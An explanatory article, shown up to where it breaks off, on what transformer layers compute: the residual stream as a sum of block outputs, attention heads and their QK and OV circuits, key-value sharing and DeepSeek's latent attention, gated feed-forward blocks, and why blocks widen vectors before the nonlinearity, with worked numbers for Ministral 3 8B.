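# What transformer layers do to their hidden representations: widening, nonlinear computation, compression, and why the result is hard to interpret

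## What are a transformer's layers and its residual stream?

A transformer is a neural network that turns a text into a list of vectors, one for each piece of the text. It then revises those vectors in a series of steps, called layers, and uses the last vector in the list to predict what comes next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks compute, describes the transformer as the dominant architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

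Given the text so far, a language model of this kind assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. A program then picks one piece, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A long answer takes a few thousand of these rounds.

Ministral 3 8B, which the French company Mistral AI released in December 2025, is a convenient specimen, because its sizes are public and its layout is ordinary. The company's technical report, *Ministral 3* (2026), and Hugging Face's *Ministral3*, a documentation page for the software that runs the model, give these sizes:

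| Quantity | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|
| Layers | 34 |
| Model width (d) | 4,096 |
| Hidden width of the feed-forward block (m) | 14,336 |
| Attention heads per layer | 32, each 128 wide |
| Vocabulary | 131,072 tokens |

The 32 heads share 8 sets of keys and values, which saves memory. The model is also dense, meaning that every token passes through the same feed-forward block in a given layer. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) reproduces a June 2026 ranking in which most of the leading open models are mixtures of experts, which split the feed-forward block into many smaller ones and send each token through only a few. Google's Gemma 4 31B was the highest-ranked dense model. Dense models are easier to explain because each layer has a single hidden width. The additions that make up the residual stream are the same in both designs.

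### From text to vectors and back

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which can be words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or single bytes from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The vocabulary's size is a design choice. Gemma 4's has about 262,000 entries, twice as many as Ministral's, and its tokenizer also splits numbers into digits. Each entry has an index number, and the model receives only the index numbers of the text's tokens.

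The embedding is a table that turns a token's index number into a vector. It has one row of d numbers for each vocabulary entry, and the model embeds a token by copying its row. In Ministral 3 8B, the table has 131,072 rows of 4,096 numbers, or about 537 million trained values. A token gets the same row wherever it occurs, so "bank" in a sentence about a river and "bank" in a sentence about a mortgage enter the first layer as identical vectors. The layers have to distinguish the two meanings. In this model, they also have to add information about word order, which they do inside the attention blocks.

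Some linear algebra is unavoidable from here on, though six terms cover most of it.

- A **vector** is a list of numbers, which one can also picture as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries.
- A **direction** is where such an arrow points, whatever its length. A model can record a property of the text by how far a vector extends along a particular direction.
- A **matrix** is a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another, each number of the output being a weighted sum of the numbers of the input.
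- A **subspace** is a flat slice of a space through its origin, like a line or a plane inside a three-dimensional room.
- A **projection**, strictly, drops a vector onto a subspace as a lamp drops a shadow onto a wall, but writers on transformers use the word for any multiplication by a matrix that carries a vector into another space, wider or narrower.
- The **rank** of a matrix is the number of independent directions that its outputs can span, so that a matrix that squeezes 4,096 numbers through 128 and out again has a rank of at most 128, however large it looks.

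The last layer is followed by another large matrix, the unembedding, which holds one vector of width d for each vocabulary entry. Each entry's score, called a logit, is the dot product of its vector with the token's final vector, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, giving probabilities that sum to one. The 3B model of the Ministral family reuses its embedding table as the unembedding, because two tables would take up too large a share of such a small model. The 8B model keeps separate tables, which together contain more than a billion parameters.

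### What each layer adds

The model has 34 layers between embedding and unembedding, all with the same structure but different trained parameters. Each layer has an attention block, which brings information from earlier tokens' vectors into the current token's vector, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately. Each block computes a correction of the same width as the vector it receives, and the model adds the correction to that vector.

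Write x₀ for a token's embedding and xₖ for its vector after layer k. Layer k then makes two additions, which Barez and colleagues give in much the same form:

hₖ = xₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(xₖ₋₁)

xₖ = hₖ + FFₖ(hₖ)

(Attnₖ also takes in the vectors of earlier tokens at the same depth, which the shorthand leaves out.) Substitute the first line into the second, do the same for every layer below, and the vector that reaches the end of Ministral 3 8B turns out to be

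x₃₄ = x₀ + Attn₁ + FF₁ + Attn₂ + FF₂ + … + Attn₃₄ + FF₃₄

where each name now stands for the output of that block. It is a sum of 69 vectors, one embedding and 68 corrections. The residual stream is this running sum, one vector per token, at whatever depth one looks at it. The word "residual" refers to the fact that a block only has to produce the difference between the old vector and the new one.

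A toy model with d = 3, one layer and a vocabulary of two words shows how the blocks' additions lead to a prediction. The embedding is (1, 0, 2). The attention block adds (0, 2, −1), which gives (1, 2, 1), and the feed-forward block adds (1, −1, 0), which gives (2, 1, 1). The unembedding holds (1, 0, 1) for "cat" and (0, 1, 0) for "dog", so the logits are 3 and 1. Softmax turns them into probabilities of about 88% for "cat" and 12% for "dog".

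We can also take the dot products before adding the vectors. For "cat", the embedding contributes 3, the attention block −1 and the feed-forward block 1; for "dog", the contributions are 0, 2 and −1. The totals are the same as before, but the split shows that the attention block shifted the prediction towards "dog". *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives this split for a model of any depth. It is a standard way to measure how much a component contributes directly to a prediction.

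What layer 20 adds depends nonlinearly on everything that layers 1 to 19 have added. Removing a block would therefore change every later term in the sum, whereas subtracting the block's own term removes only its direct contribution and leaves the later terms unchanged.

The equations also omit normalisation, which rescales the vector before each block uses it and usually once more before the unembedding. Barez and colleagues justify the omission by arguing that, for a fixed input, normalisation is close to a linear operation with a single scaling factor. Most of it can then be merged into the neighbouring matrices, and the remaining factor only reweights the contributions. Because that factor changes with the input, a split of the logits into contributions applies only to the text it was computed for.

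One of the 69 terms passes through no layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) isolates this term by considering a transformer with zero layers, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. Such a model has no access to earlier text, so at best it can approximate how often one token follows another. Every full-sized transformer also contains this direct path, which seems to help with pairs that general rules of grammar do not explain, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

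### The stream as a communication channel

Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic describe the residual stream as a communication channel because it "doesn't do any processing itself" and all layers communicate through it. Processing happens inside the blocks. A block "reads" the stream by multiplying the current vector by a matrix, and "writes" to it by adding its result. Elhage and colleagues point out that such a linear design is unusual. Even ResNets, the image-recognition networks that resemble transformers most closely in this respect, apply nonlinear functions to their running sum or at the points where layers access it.

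Whatever layer 3 adds is still part of the sum at layer 30, unless some block in between adds the negative of it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this kind of deletion in some hidden units whose output weights pointed nearly opposite to their input weights, so that the units would subtract roughly what they had detected.

A wide stream also lets layers keep their outputs separate. An attention head in Ministral 3 8B writes into a subspace of at most 128 dimensions. Two heads can use subspaces that do not overlap, and a later block whose matrix maps one of these subspaces to zero is unaffected by its contents. But a width of 4,096 has room for only 32 separate subspaces of that size, enough for one layer's heads. The whole model has 1,088 heads and 487,424 hidden units that all write to the same stream, so they have to share dimensions. The leading account of how they do so is called superposition.

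The individual coordinates of the stream have no special role in the equations. If you rotated the whole space and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly the same. Elhage and colleagues therefore say that the stream has no privileged basis.

Mistral AI used this freedom to make its 8B model. It cut down an early version of its 14B model, whose stream is 5,120 wide, and then trained the smaller model to match the predictions of a larger one. To narrow the stream, the engineers collected vectors from all the layers and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. Because all the layers share one stream, the engineers used this analysis to derive a single rotation for the entire network, and kept 4,096 of the rotated dimensions.

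They used a different method to narrow the feed-forward blocks from 16,384 to 14,336 hidden units. They scored each unit by its average absolute output and dropped the lowest-scoring units one by one. Rotation would not have worked there because the activation function acts on each coordinate of the wide vector separately, so rotating the vector before that step would change what the block computes.

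The experiments in the 2021 paper used models with at most two layers and only attention blocks. This limitation has little bearing on the description of the residual stream as a channel, which follows from the additions themselves and which Barez and colleagues still rely on in 2026. But claims about how a trained model uses the channel, such as the claim that it deletes old contents, are empirical and may not hold for a model with 34 layers and feed-forward blocks.

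### Two ambiguous terms

"Hidden dimension" can mean either of the two widths in the table above. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026), which tabulates the published configurations of open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters, uses it for the model width d and calls the feed-forward block's width the "intermediate dimension". *Olmo 3* (2025) likewise lists the stream widths of its two open models, 4,096 and 5,120, under "hidden size".

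*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) notes that in the code of Google's Gemma 3 1B, the variable hidden_dim is instead the width inside the feed-forward block. That width is 6 × 1,152 = 6,912, six times the width of the stream. The *Ministral 3* report uses both conventions on the same page, where "hidden dimension pruning" means narrowing the stream but the function prune_hidden_dims narrows the feed-forward block.

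A model's configuration file is the safest guide to its widths. In the format that Hugging Face documents, hidden_size is the model width (4,096 for Ministral 3 8B) and intermediate_size is the hidden width (14,336). The word "hidden" is still ambiguous, because "hidden states" are vectors in the residual stream, whereas "hidden units" are coordinates of the wide vector inside the feed-forward block.

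"Expansion and compression" is ambiguous. It can refer to changes in a vector's width inside each layer. The feed-forward block widens the vector from 4,096 numbers to 14,336 and then narrows it back (an expansion ratio of 3.5), while each attention head narrows it from 4,096 to 128 and then widens it back. The architecture fixes these widths before training, and they are the same in every layer and for every token.

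It can also refer to a change across depth. The nominal width is the same at every layer. The software can return 35 sets of vectors for a text, the embeddings and one set after each layer, and every vector has 4,096 dimensions. But the number of those dimensions the vectors occupy may vary. A room has three dimensions, but if every object lies on one tabletop, two numbers are enough to locate each object. Similarly, the vectors of many thousands of tokens might lie close to a low-dimensional subspace after one layer and spread over a much higher-dimensional one ten layers later.

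In a footnote that gives no percentages, Elhage and colleagues reported that in models with a wide stream, the embedding and unembedding at the two ends of the network mostly used a relatively small fraction of the dimensions, which left the rest free for the layers. If the number of dimensions in use rose through the first layers and fell again towards the last, that would also be an expansion and compression, but it would result from training and would not appear in a configuration file. Detecting it would require running text through the model and measuring the vectors. It can't be inferred from the widening inside the layers, because a model could take every vector from 4,096 to 14,336 dimensions and back 34 times while the number in use stayed the same from the first layer to the last.

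## What happens to a token's vector inside one layer?

In a layer of Ministral 3 8B, each attention head first narrows a token's vector to 128 dimensions, and the feed-forward block then widens it to 14,336.

Multiplication by seven matrices makes up nearly all of a layer's computation. A matrix of shape r × c turns a vector of c numbers into a vector of r numbers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports the same layer widths and number of heads for Llama 3 8B, an older model from Meta, so counts for one model's layers hold for the other's.

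| Matrix | Shape | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Query (32 heads × 128 rows) | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Key (8 sets × 128 rows) | 1,024 × 4,096 | 4.2 million |
| Value (8 sets × 128 rows) | 1,024 × 4,096 | 4.2 million |
| Attention output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Gate projection | 14,336 × 4,096 | 58.7 million |
| Up-projection | 14,336 × 4,096 | 58.7 million |
| Down-projection | 4,096 × 14,336 | 58.7 million |
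| One layer | | 218.1 million |

Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, put Llama 3 8B at about 8.03 billion parameters. Its 32 layers, at 218.1 million each, and two vocabulary tables, at 525 million each, add up to the same total, so the other parts have almost no parameters. Neither block in a layer has bias terms (constants added after a multiplication), according to the model's configuration, reprinted in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025). The two normalisation steps in each layer together have 8,192 parameters.

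The feed-forward matrices hold 81% of the layer's parameters and about 70% of the whole model's, including the vocabulary tables. Tarasov and colleagues give two thirds as the typical share. A single layer of the original transformer also has this share, because its attention block has four d × d matrices (4d² parameters) and its feed-forward block has two 4d × d matrices (8d² parameters).

### Rescaling the input

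Each block works on a rescaled copy of the token's vector, while the stream keeps the original. The usual method in recent models is RMSNorm. It divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a trained weight γ:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. In practice, a tiny constant under the root prevents division by zero. For x = (3, −4), the root mean square is 3.54, so with weights of 1 the result is (0.85, −1.13). The vector (30, −40) gives the same result. Before multiplying by the weights, RMSNorm keeps a vector's direction but discards its length, so every vector of 4,096 coordinates ends up with a length of √4,096 = 64.

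LayerNorm, the older method, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates before dividing. Ferrando and colleagues note that modern models normalise before each block, while early transformers normalised after it.

### From 4,096 dimensions to 128 and back

Write xᵢ for the rescaled vector of token i. An attention head multiplies it by three matrices of shape 128 × 4,096 and gets three short vectors, the query, the key and the value:

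qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ,  kᵢ = W_K xᵢ,  vᵢ = W_V xᵢ

The head then compares token i's query with the key of every token j up to and including i. The score is a dot product, divided by the square root of the head's width:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √128

If the coordinates of queries and keys were independent and of typical size 1, a sum of 128 products would have a typical size of √128, or about 11.3. Scores that large would make the softmax put nearly all its weight on one token. Dividing the scores by √128 brings them back to a typical size of 1, which makes training more stable, according to Tarasov and colleagues.

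Softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢᵢ))

During training, the model processes all the tokens of a text together, so the program has to stop each token from drawing on later ones. It does this by adding minus infinity to the later tokens' scores, which makes their weights zero.

Finally, the head averages the values with these weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix of shape 4,096 × 128, which restores the width of the stream:

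rᵢ = aᵢ₁v₁ + … + aᵢᵢvᵢ

outputᵢ = W_O rᵢ

Suppose a toy attention head is two dimensions wide and three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. If the tokens' values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), their weighted average is about (0.76, 0.33). All three tokens contribute because softmax gives every finite score a weight above zero.

Apart from excluding later tokens, these formulas don't depend on word order. Ministral and Llama add position information with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of coordinates in each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position. The dot product of a rotated query and key depends on the difference between their angles, so the score depends on how far apart the two tokens are. RoPE doesn't rotate the values, so a head can, for example, give more weight to the preceding token without copying any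 information about position.

### Thirty-two heads, one sum

Most descriptions of the attention block have it join the 32 results end to end into one vector of 32 × 128 = 4,096 numbers and multiply that vector by a single output matrix of 4,096 × 4,096. This sounds as if the output matrix blended the heads together. Elhage and colleagues point out that it does no such thing. Cut the large matrix into 32 blocks of 128 columns each, one for each head, and the product separates:

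W_O [r¹; r²; …; r³²] = W_O¹ r¹ + W_O² r² + … + W_O³² r³²

The superscripts number the heads. Suppose two heads produce the single numbers 3 and 5, and the output matrix has the columns (1, 0) and (1, 2). Multiplying the joined vector (3, 5) by the matrix gives (3 + 5, 0 + 10) = (8, 10). Treating the heads separately gives the same vector, 3 × (1, 0) + 5 × (1, 2) = (8, 10).

Programs join the heads' results because one large multiplication runs faster than 32 small ones. The sum is more useful for analysing the model, since each head then makes its own addition to the stream. Written this way, the last residual vector in Ministral 3 8B has 1,123 terms instead of 69: the embedding, 34 feed-forward outputs and 1,088 head outputs.

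The heads in a layer also work in parallel on the same rescaled vectors, so a head can use another head's output only if that head is in an earlier layer.

### Which tokens a head uses, and what it copies

The four matrices of a head come in two pairs that do separate jobs. Substituting the definitions of query and key into the score gives

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ / √128

and substituting the value into the output gives

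outputᵢ = aᵢ₁ (W_O W_V) x₁ + … + aᵢᵢ (W_O W_V) xᵢ

The product W_Qᵀ W_K, where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, determines how strongly token i attends to token j. W_O W_V determines what the head adds to token i's vector if it attends to token j. Elhage and colleagues named the two products the query-key (QK) circuit and the output-value (OV) circuit.

Suppose a head's queries and keys match whenever one token directly follows another, and its value and output matrices copy a token's identity. The head would then add the identity of the preceding token to each token's vector. Another head with the same QK circuit but a different OV circuit would attend to the same tokens and copy something else, perhaps whether the token was a verb.

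Both products are 4,096 × 4,096 matrices with a rank of at most 128. An OV circuit's output therefore depends on each token's vector along at most 128 directions of the stream, and differences along the other 3,968 or more don't affect it. The directions it writes to can differ from those it reads, so a head can copy information from one part of the stream to another.

The merged matrices are used for analysis, not for running the model, because each has 16.8 million entries, while its two factors have about 1 million together. Like the stream, a head's value space has no privileged basis, so the individual coordinates of a value vector have no meaning. Rotating that space changes W_O and W_V but not their product.

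RoPE complicates the QK circuit but doesn't affect the OV circuit. It inserts position-dependent rotations between W_Qᵀ and W_K, and their combined effect depends on the distance between the tokens. A head in Ministral 3 8B therefore has a slightly different QK matrix for every distance, instead of the single matrix in the formula above.

### Sharing keys and values

While a model writes an answer, the program compares each new token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens. Later tokens cannot influence earlier vectors, so the earlier tokens' keys and values never change. The program stores them in the KV cache and reuses them at every step.

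Ministral 3 8B has only 8 sets of keys and values for its 32 heads, to keep its cache small. Four heads share each set. The layer stores 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers per token, whereas 32 separate sets would take 8,192. Over 34 layers, at two bytes per number, that is about 139 kilobytes per token. The cache for a text of 100,000 tokens takes up 14 gigabytes, and would take up 56 without sharing.

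*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) places this arrangement, grouped-query attention, between the original multi-head attention, in which every head has its own keys and values, and multi-query attention, in which all heads share a single set.

Four heads that share a key matrix and a value matrix can still attend to different tokens, because their queries differ, and write to different parts of the stream, because their output matrices differ. But they all copy from the same 128 numbers per token. The layer's eight value matrices produce 8 × 128 = 1,024 numbers per token, so what all 32 heads together copy from a token depends on at most 1,024 directions of its 4,096-dimensional vector.

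### Compressing keys and values further

DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, reduces the cache in a different way. Its stream is 7,168 wide, and each layer has 128 attention heads, each 128 wide. Together the heads have 16,384 dimensions, more than twice the width of the stream. Storing separate keys and values for every head would take 32,768 numbers per token in each layer, but the cache described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) holds 576.

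The method is multi-head latent attention, or MLA. A down-projection first compresses the token's vector to 512 numbers, the latent vector c, and each head has its own matrices for expanding c into a key and a value:

cⱼ = W_DKV xⱼ  (7,168 → 512)

kⱼ = W_UK cⱼ,  vⱼ = W_UV cⱼ  (512 → 128 for each head)

This would save memory but cost a lot of time if the program had to expand every stored latent vector again for each new token. It can avoid that by rearranging the multiplication, as *MLAfication* (2026) shows in a few lines:

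qᵢ · (W_UK cⱼ) = (W_UKᵀ qᵢ) · cⱼ

On the left, the program expands the latent vector of every earlier token. On the right, it transforms the new query and compares it with the latent vectors directly. The same method works for values because a weighted average of expanded vectors equals the expansion of the weighted average, so the program averages the latent vectors first and applies W_UV once.

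With rotary encoding, the model could not apply W_UK just once on the query's side, because a rotation that differs for every earlier token would sit between the query and W_UK. DeepSeek therefore kept position out of the latent vector. Each token gets an additional key of 64 numbers, which carries the rotation and which all 128 heads share, and each head gets an additional query of 64 numbers to match it. A head adds the two dot products and divides by √(128 + 64). The values come from the latent vector alone. The cache then holds 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token, 57 times fewer than separate keys and values would need.

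*Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, goes one step further and merges the value and output matrices into a single matrix that maps the averaged latent vectors of all heads back to the stream. For DeepSeek-V3, the merged matrix would have 7,168 × 65,536 entries, or 470 million, whereas the separate matrices have 126 million in total. The advantage of MLA in use therefore comes from the order of the multiplications, and storing the merged matrix would lose part of that advantage.

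The smaller cache also requires more arithmetic. After the rearrangement, each head compares vectors of 576 numbers instead of 192, and averages vectors of 512 numbers instead of 128. *NVFP4-MLA* (2026), a paper on storing the same cache in four-bit numbers, finds that computation tends to limit text generation with MLA, while Tarasov and colleagues say that memory traffic usually limits it with ordinary attention.

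DeepSeek also compresses the queries to 1,536 numbers, but only to save memory during training. It applies an additional RMSNorm to the latent vectors.

In Ministral's layer, the values can depend on at most a quarter of the stream's dimensions. In DeepSeek-V3, they can depend on at most 512 out of 7,168, or about 7%. DeepSeek states that MLA performs about as well as standard multi-head attention, and cites the validation done on its earlier model, DeepSeek-V2. If that is right, a layer can use surprisingly few dimensions to pass information between tokens. This doesn't show how much of a vector the feed-forward block needs, since that block receives the full width.

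### The feed-forward block

After the attention block's addition, the layer rescales the vector again and passes the result to the feed-forward block. In its original form the block has two matrices, with an activation function g between them:

FF(h) = W_down g(W_up h)

W_up maps the vector h from d numbers to m, g changes each of the m numbers separately, and W_down maps the result back to d numbers. Because the block processes each token separately, it can use information about earlier words only if attention heads have already copied it into the current token's vector.

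As with the heads, one can write the block as a sum. Let wᵤ be row u of W_up and oᵤ column u of W_down. Then

FF(h) = g(w₁ · h) o₁ + g(w₂ · h) o₂ + … + g(wₘ · h) oₘ

Each hidden unit has an input vector, which determines what it responds to, and an output vector, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its response. These two vectors, of 4,096 numbers each, describe the unit completely. Some researchers treat the pairs as entries in a memory.

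The simplest activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A block with two dimensions, four hidden units and no normalisation is small enough to work through by hand. Its up-projection has the rows (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Its down-projection adds units 1 and 2 to make the first output and units 3 and 4 to make the second. For the stream vector h = (1, −2):

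- the up-projection gives (1, −1, −2, 2);
- ReLU turns this into (1, 0, 0, 2);
- the down-projection gives (1 + 0, 0 + 2) = (1, 2);
- the addition gives (1, −2) + (1, 2) = (2, 0).

Without ReLU, the down-projection receives (1, −1, −2, 2) and outputs (0, 0). It outputs (0, 0) for every input, because units 1 and 2 always cancel, as do units 3 and 4. With ReLU, the block computes the absolute value of each coordinate. Adding this result to the token's vector doubles each positive coordinate and sets each negative one to zero.

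A matrix alone cannot compute a number's absolute value, because any matrix that turns 1 into 1 must turn −1 into −1, and the absolute value of −1 is 1.

The cancellation is specific to this example, but without an activation function, W_down W_up is a single d × d matrix in a block of any size. A two-matrix block with the widths of Ministral 3 8B would then use 117 million parameters to do what 16.8 million could do equally well, and the 14,336 dimensions in the middle would add nothing. With an activation function, how wide the block should be depends partly on how much those dimensions add.

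### Smoother functions and gates

Two smoother functions have largely replaced ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero. GELU (Gaussian error linear unit) multiplies z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. SiLU (sigmoid linear unit), also called Swish, multiplies z by the sigmoid 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises from 0 to 1.

| z | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
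| −1 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.95 | 1.76 |

GELU and SiLU are close to ReLU for large positive and negative inputs. For negative inputs near zero, they output small negative numbers instead of zero, so a hidden unit is rarely completely inactive. In the four-unit block, GELU would give about (0.68, 1.91) and SiLU about (0.46, 1.52), which are smooth approximations of the absolute values (1, 2).

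Most current models go further and use two wide vectors. One matrix computes a gate for each hidden unit, another computes the unit's content, and the block multiplies them:

FF(h) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h)

This is SwiGLU, a gated linear unit with Swish as its activation function. Suppose a unit has gate row (1, 0) and up row (0, −1). For h = (1, −2), the gate is SiLU(1) = 0.73, the content is 2, and the unit's value is 1.46. For h = (−6, −2), the content is still 2, but the gate is SiLU(−6) = −0.015, so the unit contributes almost nothing. The content can also be negative, so a gated unit can push the stream strongly along its output vector or against it, while a ReLU unit can only push one way. Describing a gated unit takes three vectors (its gate row, up row and output vector), one more than a ReLU unit needs.

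The third matrix raises the parameter count from 2dm to 3dm. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) cut the hidden width of the gated blocks by a third so that they had as many parameters as the ungated blocks he compared them with. With d = 768, two matrices at m = 3,072 and three matrices at m = 2,048 both total 4.7 million parameters. Ministral's gated block, with m = 14,336, has 176 million parameters, the same as an ungated block with m = 21,504.

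Shazeer, then at Google, trained versions of the T5 model to fill in missing stretches of text. All had the same number of parameters and used the same amount of computation. He then measured each version's log-perplexity (lower is better) on held-out text.

| Feed-forward block | Log-perplexity after 524,288 steps |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 |
| GELU | 1.679 |
| Swish (SiLU) | 1.683 |
| Bilinear (two wide vectors multiplied, no activation function) | 1.648 |
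| Gated with ReLU | 1.645 |
| Gated with Swish (SwiGLU) | 1.636 |
| Gated with GELU | 1.633 |

The choice among the three plain functions made hardly any difference. Multiplying two wide vectors helped, and most of the gain remained in the bilinear version, which has no activation function. It doesn't need one because a product of two linear functions is already nonlinear. Perplexity was about 4% lower with SwiGLU than with ReLU.

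Shazeer ran each full-length training only once, but he also trained four shorter runs of each version to see how much results varied by chance. Their standard deviations were at most 0.010, while SwiGLU led ReLU by 0.053 at that stage, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The advantage was less consistent on practical tasks. The average score on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, rose from 72.8 to 74.6, but the difference on the question-answering set SQuAD was only 0.2 points.

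Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement, writing that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". Six years later, gating is the norm, and *Prox* (2026) calls SwiGLU the most widely adopted gated variant, giving Qwen, Llama and Mistral models as examples. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons for the advantage as poorly understood and looks for them in how gating affects the course of training.

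### Linear steps, nonlinear steps and mixing between tokens

All seven matrix multiplications are linear, so doubling the input doubles the output, and the output for a sum of two vectors is the sum of their separate outputs. None of them mixes information between tokens. The nonlinearity and the mixing come from a few operations between the matrix multiplications, and most of these operations have no trained parameters.

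| Step in a layer of Ministral 3 8B | Result for each token | Linear? | Mixes tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale | 4,096 numbers | No | No |
| Project to queries, keys and values | 4,096 + 1,024 + 1,024 numbers | Yes | No |
| Rotate queries and keys | Same sizes | Yes, at a given position | No |
| Compute scores and softmax | 32 weights for each token up to this one | No | Yes |
| Average the values | 32 × 128 numbers | Yes, for given weights | Yes |
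| Project to the stream and add | 4,096 numbers | Yes | No |
| Rescale | 4,096 numbers | No | No |
| Project to gates and contents | 14,336 + 14,336 numbers | Yes | No |
| Apply SiLU and multiply | 14,336 numbers | No | No |
| Project to the stream and add | 4,096 numbers | Yes | No |

Mixing is the only part of the layer where the number of multiplications per token depends on the length of the text. The seven matrices require 218 million multiplications per token. Comparing a token with one earlier token and averaging in the earlier token's value requires 8,192 across all 32 heads. The two totals are equal at about 27,000 earlier tokens. In longer texts, mixing requires more multiplications than all seven matrices together, even though it has no parameters.

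An attention block's nonlinearity is also limited to how much a head copies from each token and, through the rescaling, how large the copied vector is. Holding these numbers fixed at their values for a particular text makes the whole block a linear function of the tokens' vectors. The effect of one head on another in a later layer is then a product of matrices.

A similar approach works for a ReLU block, where we only need to record which units are on. In the four-unit example, units 1 and 4 are on for (1, −2) and for every other vector with a positive first coordinate and a negative second one. The block applies the same matrix to all of these vectors, keeping the first coordinate and reversing the sign of the second. SwiGLU blocks have no such regions where one matrix applies to every vector. Fixing the 14,336 gate values that the model computed for a token still leaves a linear function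 of the up-projection's input, but another token will have different gate values and so a different matrix.

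## Why widen the vector before the nonlinear step, and by how much?

In a new network with random weights, about half of ReLU's inputs are negative, so about half of the hidden units output zero and keep doing so when the input changes slightly. If a ReLU block kept its vectors at a model width of 4,096, only about 2,048 units would be on for any given token. The block's output could then respond to small changes in the token's vector along at most about 2,048 of its 4,096 directions.

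The residual stream keeps the original vector, so the model still has all of its information. But the block can't use the directions lost when units switch off, and the error signal that training sends back through the block carries no information about them. Widening the vector first helps avoid this because more units stay on after half have switched off.

Image-recognition researchers made much the same argument before language-model researchers did. In *MobileNetV2* (2018), Sandler and colleagues at Google argued that ReLU loses information in a narrow layer but can preserve it in a wide enough one. Their blocks widen the data, apply the nonlinearity, and then narrow the data again.

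### How wide is wide enough?

Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, derived a threshold. She looks at the block's Jacobian, the d × d matrix that records how fast each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. For a block without gates it is

J = W_down D W_up

D is a diagonal matrix that holds the slope of the activation function at each hidden unit. ReLU has a slope of 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so D keeps the rows of W_up that belong to active units and deletes the rest. If a fraction p of the m units is on, pm rows remain. They can span all d dimensions of the input only if there are at least d of them:

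pm ≥ d, or m/d ≥ 1/p

With random weights, d rows are also enough, and the down-projection loses no further directions. For ReLU, p is one half, so full rank takes an expansion ratio of 2. (The four-unit block worked through earlier, with two dimensions and two units on at a time, was just wide enough.)

The threshold holds only on average. With d = 4,096 and m = 8,192, the number of active units would typically vary by about 45 in either direction, so about half of all tokens would activate slightly fewer than the 4,096 units needed.

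A block at the threshold also barely responds to some of the directions it does cover. For large matrices, a result from 1967 called the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the range of factors by which the surviving rows stretch or shrink a vector. With γ = pm/d, and scaled so that the average squared factor is 1, the factors run from 1 − 1/√γ to 1 + 1/√γ. For ReLU this gives:

| Expansion ratio | γ | Smallest factor | Largest factor | Largest ÷ smallest |
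|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | unbounded |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 1.82 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 5.8 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 3.0 |

At a ratio of 4, which the original transformer used, the strongest direction gets about six times the response of the weakest. A ratio of 8 would double the block's parameters but only halve that disparity. This is a decent argument for 4, although the law covers only the up-projection and the mask, and the down-projection adds some unevenness too.

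The slopes of GELU and SiLU are almost never exactly zero, so these functions shrink rows of W_up but rarely delete one. Everett replaces p with the average squared slope, which is 0.46 for GELU and 0.38 for SiLU, and gets thresholds of about 2.2 and 2.6. These thresholds are approximate, because a GELU block could technically have full rank at a ratio of 1, though many directions would be too weak to matter. Despite their higher thresholds, GELU and SiLU both had higher effective rank than ReLU when Everett measured it at small expansion ratios.

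All of these results describe networks at initialisation, before training. One assumption behind them seems to still hold after training. In GPT-2 Medium, an older OpenAI model, the up- and down-projections of the 24 feed-forward blocks were about as unrelated as random matrices, apart from a few extreme directions. But training can change p by changing how often units are on. Everett also leaves gated units as an open question, so the derivation doesn't directly cover Ministral, Llama or DeepSeek-V3.

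### Why there is a second matrix

Widening requires a second matrix, because only vectors of width d can be added to the stream. Everett finds that the second matrix would be useful even without widening.

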